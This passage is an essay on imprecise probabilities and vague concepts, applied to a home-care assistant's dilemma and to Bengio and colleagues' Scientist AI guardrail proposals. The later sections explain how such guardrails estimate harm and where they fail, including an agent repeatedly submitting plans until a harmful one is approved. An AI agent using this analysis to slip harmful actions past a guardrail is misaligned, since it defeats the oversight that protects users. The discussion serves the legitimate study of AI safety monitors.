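- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

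Bets A and B together guarantee you $5. But Bet A is good only if the probability of rain is below 60 percent, and Bet B only if it is above 40 percent. Under maximality each bet is optional, so you may reject both and turn down the guaranteed $5. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do that.

A stricter rule could prevent this, such as betting according to the midpoint of your range, 45 percent. Elga replies that evidence too thin to justify an exact probability is also too thin to justify exact betting odds. Another suggestion is that rejecting Bet A should narrow your range to between 60 and 80 percent, so that you then accept Bet B. But your choice of bets is not evidence about whether it will rain. You could also plan to accept Bet B whenever you have rejected Bet A. Elga asks why you should keep to that plan, since Bet B's possible payoffs are the same whether or not you were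 offered Bet A.

*Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) replies that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong, and that someone with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence* (Roberts, 2013) argues that the objection fails if we understand imprecise credences as a case of vagueness. A developer can also accept Elga's conclusion about perfectly rational agents and still use ranges, since a real assistant's 0.7 depends on modelling assumptions that nobody can fully justify. The objection is then a reason to check sequences of decisions as well as single ones.

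The ends of a range also seem too exact. If the evidence doesn't support 0.7 over 0.71, it hardly supports a range that begins at 0.40 rather than 0.41. Lyon responds that our credences are usually vague, so precise numbers and precise ranges are both imperfect models of them.

### What a range can't describe

A range is a good way to express ignorance about the man, especially when different reasonable assumptions about his choices lead to different answers. But it obscures known shares of approval. If 80 percent of adult children and 40 percent of elderly patients approve of telling the daughter, "between 40 and 80 percent" makes two known facts look like one unknown fact.

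A range is misleading for borderline promises too. Williams represents them with a set of credences, but the set contains only 1 and 0, and the numbers in between matter for the decision. If we added them, the hint to the daughter would have the highest expected value wherever the probability of no promise was between about 0.45 and 0.79, so Caprice would allow it. With only 1 and 0 in the set, Caprice forbids it. (Maximality allows the hint even then, because neither alternative has a higher expected value on both sharpenings.) A reader who saw "0 to 1" on a screen would also probably conclude that the assistant knew nothing about the conversation.

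When people haven't yet decided whether a word such as "confide" covers a new kind of case, a range of probabilities doesn't help them decide. When the assistant is unsure between two moral views, a range can express how unsure it is, but the assistant would still need a common unit for the views' stakes to calculate expected choiceworthiness.

### What to report in place of 0.7

A report would be more useful if it listed each question separately and gave a probability only where that probability refers to something. A commenter on *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* suggests giving a single probability and saying how easily it would change, before using a range. This format suits the assistant's credence about the man because it shows whether asking him could change the decision.

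In the home-care case, the report might look like this:

| Question | What the assistant can report | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Would he want his daughter told, after a week's thought? | A credence of 0.7, or 0.4 to 0.9 under other reasonable assumptions | Asking him. A yes would raise 0.7 to about 0.95, and a no would lower it to about 0.21 |
| What do other people think? | 80 percent of adult children and 40 percent of elderly patients approve | Asking another group, or changing the wording |
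| Did the assistant promise? | Borderline. He asked it to tell nobody, and it answered "I understand" | Nothing more about that evening, but he could release it from any promise |
| Did he confide in it? | Unsettled, since people have mostly used the word for secrets told to people | A decision by a court, or by people in general |
| Does his health outweigh his wish for secrecy? | A credence of 0.7 that it does, assuming there are moral facts | Moral argument, but not a survey alone |
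| How much danger is he in? | A 4 percent chance of a stroke within a year | A new blood-pressure reading, or news that he is taking his pills again |

The figure 0.7 appears twice in the table, for two different claims. Combining the lines into one score would hide which claim the man could settle in a minute.

The report should also state the stakes separately, because people can dispute them without disputing any of the probabilities. If betraying a secret did only as much harm as a justified disclosure does good, the probability needed to justify telling the daughter would fall from two-thirds to one-half. A family that saw only the final +1 couldn't tell that the result was positive only because of somebody's estimate of how much harm a betrayed secret does.

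Anyone who reads the report learns the secret, so the man himself should read it first. The assistant can show him the stroke figure, tell him it isn't sure whether he took its answer as a promise, and offer to help him talk to his daughter. It can then ask what he wants it to do if he decides not to tell her and his blood pressure gets worse.

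## How does a proposed AI guardrail handle these differences?

A family can use a report that answers six questions separately, but software that must block or allow an action needs a rule that turns such answers into a yes or a no. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors have worked out one such rule in detail. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would have no goals of its own and would only estimate how probable various statements are. A guardrail, a filter that checks another AI system's actions before they take effect, would then block any action whose estimated probability of causing harm is too high.

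In this design "harm" takes the place of "matches human values", but people can be ignorant, divided or undecided about harm too.

### The most cautious plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee of wise people. Each member has a theory of the world. All the theories fit the data equally well, and one is correct, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' forecasts of harm, the majority can outweigh the one member who is right. If it adopts the most pessimistic forecast, it will never underestimate the danger, but any member can veto any action.

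As a compromise, the guardrail uses the most pessimistic forecast among the theories that are still plausible. It ranks the theories by probability and keeps a theory if it has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's starting probability, the guardrail keeps the true theory forever with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, if the true theory started at 0.2 and a developer wants 95 percent assurance, α must be below 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01.

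They tested the idea on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. The player could see each lever's features but had to learn from the payouts which features were valuable. A payout above a certain size made the machine explode and ended the game, so the most rewarding levers were also the most dangerous. Each game lasted up to 25 pulls, and they ran 10,000 games for each setting.

A guardrail that averaged over the theories prevented every explosion when the limit on acceptable risk was strict, but allowed many when it was loose. With a small α, the cautious guardrail rejected almost every pull, so the player rarely died but earned little. With a medium α, it did about as well as averaging. Even a "cheating" guardrail that knew the true theory often failed to prevent an explosion when it accepted a 10 percent risk on each pull, because 25 pulls at that risk have a 93 percent chance of causing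 one.

The experiment tested uncertainty about the world but not about the meaning of "harm", since an explosion had an exact definition. Bengio and colleagues assume that doubts about the wording of a safety rule can be included among the theories, and they list how to do this as an open problem. More data may not resolve such doubts. In one of their examples, two theories differ only in whether "harm" means that harm occurred or that someone recorded it. As long as the records are accurate, both theories predict the same data, so the data don't favor either one. The same is true of two readings of "harm" that agree about every case so far, although a cautious guardrail can keep both on its list.

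### Three readings of "harm"

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) expanded this into the Scientist AI proposal. One part of the system generates theories that explain the data, and another answers questions by averaging over those theories. The guardrail treats a safety rule the same way, considering several plausible interpretations of it.

Suppose a guardrail has to apply the rule "do no harm" to the home-care assistant's plan to tell the daughter about the pills. It considers three readings of "harm", each of which includes everything in the one before:

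| Reading | Weight | Probability of harm if the assistant tells her |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: bodily injury | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Middle: also lasting distress | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Broad: also a loss of privacy he objected to | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The last figure is below 1 because his daughter may already know. The average is

0.5 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.245.

A guardrail that used only the most probable reading would estimate a risk of 0.01 and allow the plan under almost any limit. One that averaged the readings would block it under a limit of 0.1 but allow it under a limit of 0.3. One that used the worst reading would block it under both. The 2024 rule gives one of the three figures in the last column, depending on α: 0.01 if α is above 0.375, 0.9 if α is 0.2 or less, and 0.2 in between.

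The 2025 proposal uses two different rules. In one passage, Bengio and colleagues recommend estimating the expected probability of harm across interpretations, which is the average. In their step-by-step description of the guardrail, they instead use the probability that an action violates "at least one plausible interpretation". In this example, that probability is 0.9, because anything that counts as harm on any reading also counts on the broad one. If the three kinds of harm were independent, it would be 1 − 0.99 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 0.92.

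Both approaches have drawbacks. A reading with a weight of 0.04 can add at most 0.04 to the average. With a limit of 0.05, an averaging guardrail would allow an action that was certain to be harmful on that reading, if it was harmless on the other readings. Using the worst reading avoids this, but someone has to decide which readings are plausible enough to count. The guardrail may also block every action available to the assistant. If we add a reading on which keeping a dangerous secret is harmful, the guardrail will block the assistant from staying silent too.

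### What the average takes for granted

The average is an application of the law of total probability:

P(harm) = the sum, over the readings, of P(this reading is correct) × P(harm given that it is correct).

This formula requires exactly one of the readings to be correct. That is reasonable if the doubt is about what whoever wrote the rule meant. That person may have had bodily injury in mind, and the guardrail can assign a 50 percent probability to that.

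If "harm" is vague and no reading is the correct one, the weights can't be credences of this kind. Suppose we count an outcome as definitely harmful only if it is harmful on all three readings, and as definitely harmless only if it is harmful on none. Telling the daughter then has a 0.01 probability of a definitely harmful outcome, a 0.1 probability of a definitely harmless one, and a 0.89 probability of a borderline one. Someone who saw only the 0.245 would not know that the rule probably doesn't clearly cover the outcome.

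The weights could also be the shares of people who use each definition. If half of the public uses "harm" in the narrow sense, 30 percent in the middle sense and 20 percent in the broad sense, then 0.245 is the probability that a randomly chosen person would call the outcome harmful by their own definition. This probability is sensible to estimate, but it is a prediction about people's opinions.

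Current models can do this sort of averaging when the hidden possibilities are facts. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven models for the probability of an event, and separately for the figures needed to calculate it by averaging over an unstated cause, such as which of three faults a machine had. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the stated and calculated probabilities differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. Gemini 3.8 Flash still had a typical inconsistency of 0.28 in log-odds when Potash reworded the questions, which is enough to turn 0.245 into about 0.20 or 0.30. The gaps were largest for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 when the evidence was verbal and the event depended on several linked claims, as it often would with a safety rule. In every model, larger gaps tended to go with less accurate answers, so a developer could use them as a warning sign.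 But Potash could calculate the correct answer to every question, and nobody can calculate the correct weight for the broad reading of "harm".

### "Someone said X" and "X"

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most precise account of what the system's probabilities are about. The predictor assigns probabilities to statements that each describe a determinate property of the world, and so are either true or false. "Hello!" and "Red is the best color" don't qualify, so before training, software rewrites them as statements that do, such as "Yoshua uttered Hello!" and "Yoshua prefers the color red over others".

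The software also labels most text as a record that somebody said something. When the Flat Earth Society writes in its FAQ that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the predictor learns only that the Society made this claim. It must treat "the Earth is accelerating upward" as a separate hypothesis. That hypothesis might help explain why someone wrote the sentence, but the rest of the data makes it very improbable. The software labels only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements as facts.

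This separation is useful in the man's case. "He said to tell nobody" is a record, while "He would want his daughter told if he thought it over for a week" is a hypothesis, and his words are evidence about it. A system that only imitated human writing could easily treat the two as the same.

### Five claims for one predictor

The hypothesis about what the man would want suits this design better than the other ways of understanding the assistant's 0.7, if there is a fact about what he would want, but the guarantee is still limited. Bengio and colleagues argue that, with enough computing power, the predictor will approach the probability that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would reach from the same data and starting assumptions. Those assumptions favour theories with short descriptions, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this preference isn't enough to determine what the man wants. The predictor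 would also have read a vast amount of what people write about each other's wishes. This may supply some of the missing assumptions, though only as records of what people said.

Surveys are easy to represent as records of what people said, and the predictor can use them to estimate what share of a larger population would call telling the daughter acceptable. However, the design also requires the predictor to consider whether each asserted claim is true, so it has to give "telling her is acceptable" a probability of its own unless the software classes the sentence as a preference, like the one about red. Whoever builds the software therefore has to take a position, perhaps without noticing, on whether such claims can be true.

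The borderline promise is hard to fit into this proposal because each statement is either true or false in each of the predictor's possible worlds. If "the assistant promised" is one of the statements, the predictor has to treat it as epistemicists do, as a claim with a hidden answer. A developer could exclude the statement as indeterminate and use the exact words of the conversation instead. But excluding every vague statement would exclude most statements about harm.

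Bengio and colleagues want any remaining ambiguity to show up as uncertainty in the predictor's answers. This is right for an ambiguous sentence whose speaker meant one thing or the other. For a statement about a borderline promise, the ideal probability would still be a definite number, because it follows mathematically from the data and the starting assumptions. The predictor could match that number exactly even if nothing in the world made the statement true or false.

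A further problem is that people have rarely applied the word "confide" to machines. Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to learn what a statement means from its paraphrases, translations, contradictions and links to measurements. Where these connections are weak, they want the predictor to be uncertain or give no answer. That is sensible, but it leaves open how people should extend the word to machines.

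The design does better with a forecast of how a court will rule, even if the forecast influences the judges. The released number must be one that the predictor would still give after accounting for the effect of releasing it. For the court in the earlier example, that number is 0.8. The predictor would have no incentive to exaggerate, because its training never rewards it for the effects of its released forecasts. With the more deferential court, both 0.95 and 0.05 meet the condition. Separate code then has to choose between them, for example by picking the forecast less likely to lead to harm. People can at least inspect the rules it uses to choose.

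### How far the reply on morality goes

The fifth claim is that telling the daughter is morally right. Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that their method must take sides on non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgments can't be true or false. They reply that everyone can agree on whether a particular person said "torture is wrong", even if they disagree about whether the claim itself can be true or false.

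This answers the objection as far as the training data are concerned. But the guardrail has to ask whether an action will cause harm, which is a different question from what people have said about harm. Its designers could phrase the question in several ways:

- "He will be distressed for more than a month" is close to an ordinary factual claim, but someone has already decided that this kind of distress is what matters.
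- "Most adults would call the result harmful" is true or false too, but it is about public opinion.
- "Telling her wrongs him" asks directly about morality, and the reply gives no reason to think that it has an answer.

Bengio and colleagues accept part of this. They say that even for someone who believes contested claims have definite truth values, the system offers "no guarantee of convergence to the moral truth". They limit their argument for accuracy to claims that have determinate truth values. This limit is reasonable, but it means the argument doesn't cover any guardrail whose definition of harm contains words like "wrongs", "unfair" or "unjustified". It also doesn't identify which claims are determinate, and people who disagree about vagueness or metaethics will disagree about that too.

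### More harmful than doing nothing

In the 2026 design, the guardrail no longer checks whether the probability of harm is above a fixed limit. It compares the log-odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the log-odds if it withholds the answer, and blocks the release if the increase is too large. (The log-odds of a probability *p* are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), so a given increase always multiplies the odds by the same factor.)

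In the case of the man's secret, the guardrail compares telling the daughter with staying silent. Suppose that if the assistant stays silent, the probability of harm is 0.04 on the narrow reading, because of the risk of a stroke, 0.06 on the middle reading and 0.1 on the broad one. The average is 0.058. Telling her raises the average to 0.245, which multiplies the odds of harm by about 5. On the broad reading alone, telling her raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, which multiplies the odds by 81. A guardrail that uses the average and blocks any action that multiplies the odds by 10 or more would let the assistant tell her.

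As Bengio and colleagues say, a plausible hazardous reading by itself pushes the guardrail towards withholding, but only in proportion to the reading's weight, which here is too small to change the outcome.

The comparison also assumes that withholding is the safe choice. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that cases in which doing nothing is risky need a separate analysis, and the man's case is one of them. On the narrow reading, telling his daughter lowers the probability of harm from 0.04 to 0.01, so an assistant that stays silent whenever it is in doubt would choose the more dangerous option.

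### Who chooses the harmful event?

The main theorem in the 2026 paper concerns predictors that make coordinated errors. Under certain assumptions about training, Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that allows much more harm than constant silence would. They illustrate why with a mental-health chatbot that seriously harms 100 users over 100 risky exchanges each. To allow this harm, the guardrail would have to miss 10,000 warnings. If 1 percent of comparable predictors would miss any given warning, and the errors were independent, the fraction that would miss all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the figures are illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

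A misunderstanding of "harm" would cause the same error across all 10,000 exchanges. Suppose the ideal Bayesian reasoner gives very little weight to a reading on which emotional dependence on a chatbot is harmful. A predictor that copied this reasoner perfectly would approve every exchange for the same reason. Because the theorem measures danger by the ideal reasoner's own estimate of harm, it wouldn't class that predictor as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues say that whether the reasoner recognises the relevant hazards is a separate question, which their theorems don't settle.

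They leave the choice of the harmful event to people because it is a normative decision, which no amount of computing power could make for the designers. They describe finding the right event as an important and very difficult question, and they don't resolve it. If the designers define harm as "a disclosure he would reject after a week's thought", the guardrail's probability will be about the man, but if they define it as "a disclosure most patients would reject", it will be about a group.

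An exact definition wouldn't make the guardrail perfect either. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for language models that can produce any finite text, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. No such algorithm exists for some precisely defined policies, so a filter that blocks everything they forbid must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. The proof doesn't show how often a real filter would make mistakes.

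Bengio and colleagues argue that the definition of harm needn't be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis, and the predictor isn't trained to get around it. This is a good reply to the worry that the predictor will exploit loopholes. It is weaker when the guardrail is checking an AI agent that pursues goals, which is one of the main uses they propose. If the guardrail wrongly approves 1 in 1,000 harmful plans and its errors are independent, an agent that submits 1,000 such plans has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one approved. Bengio and colleagues themselves say that a definition of harm able to withstand this kind of pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own.
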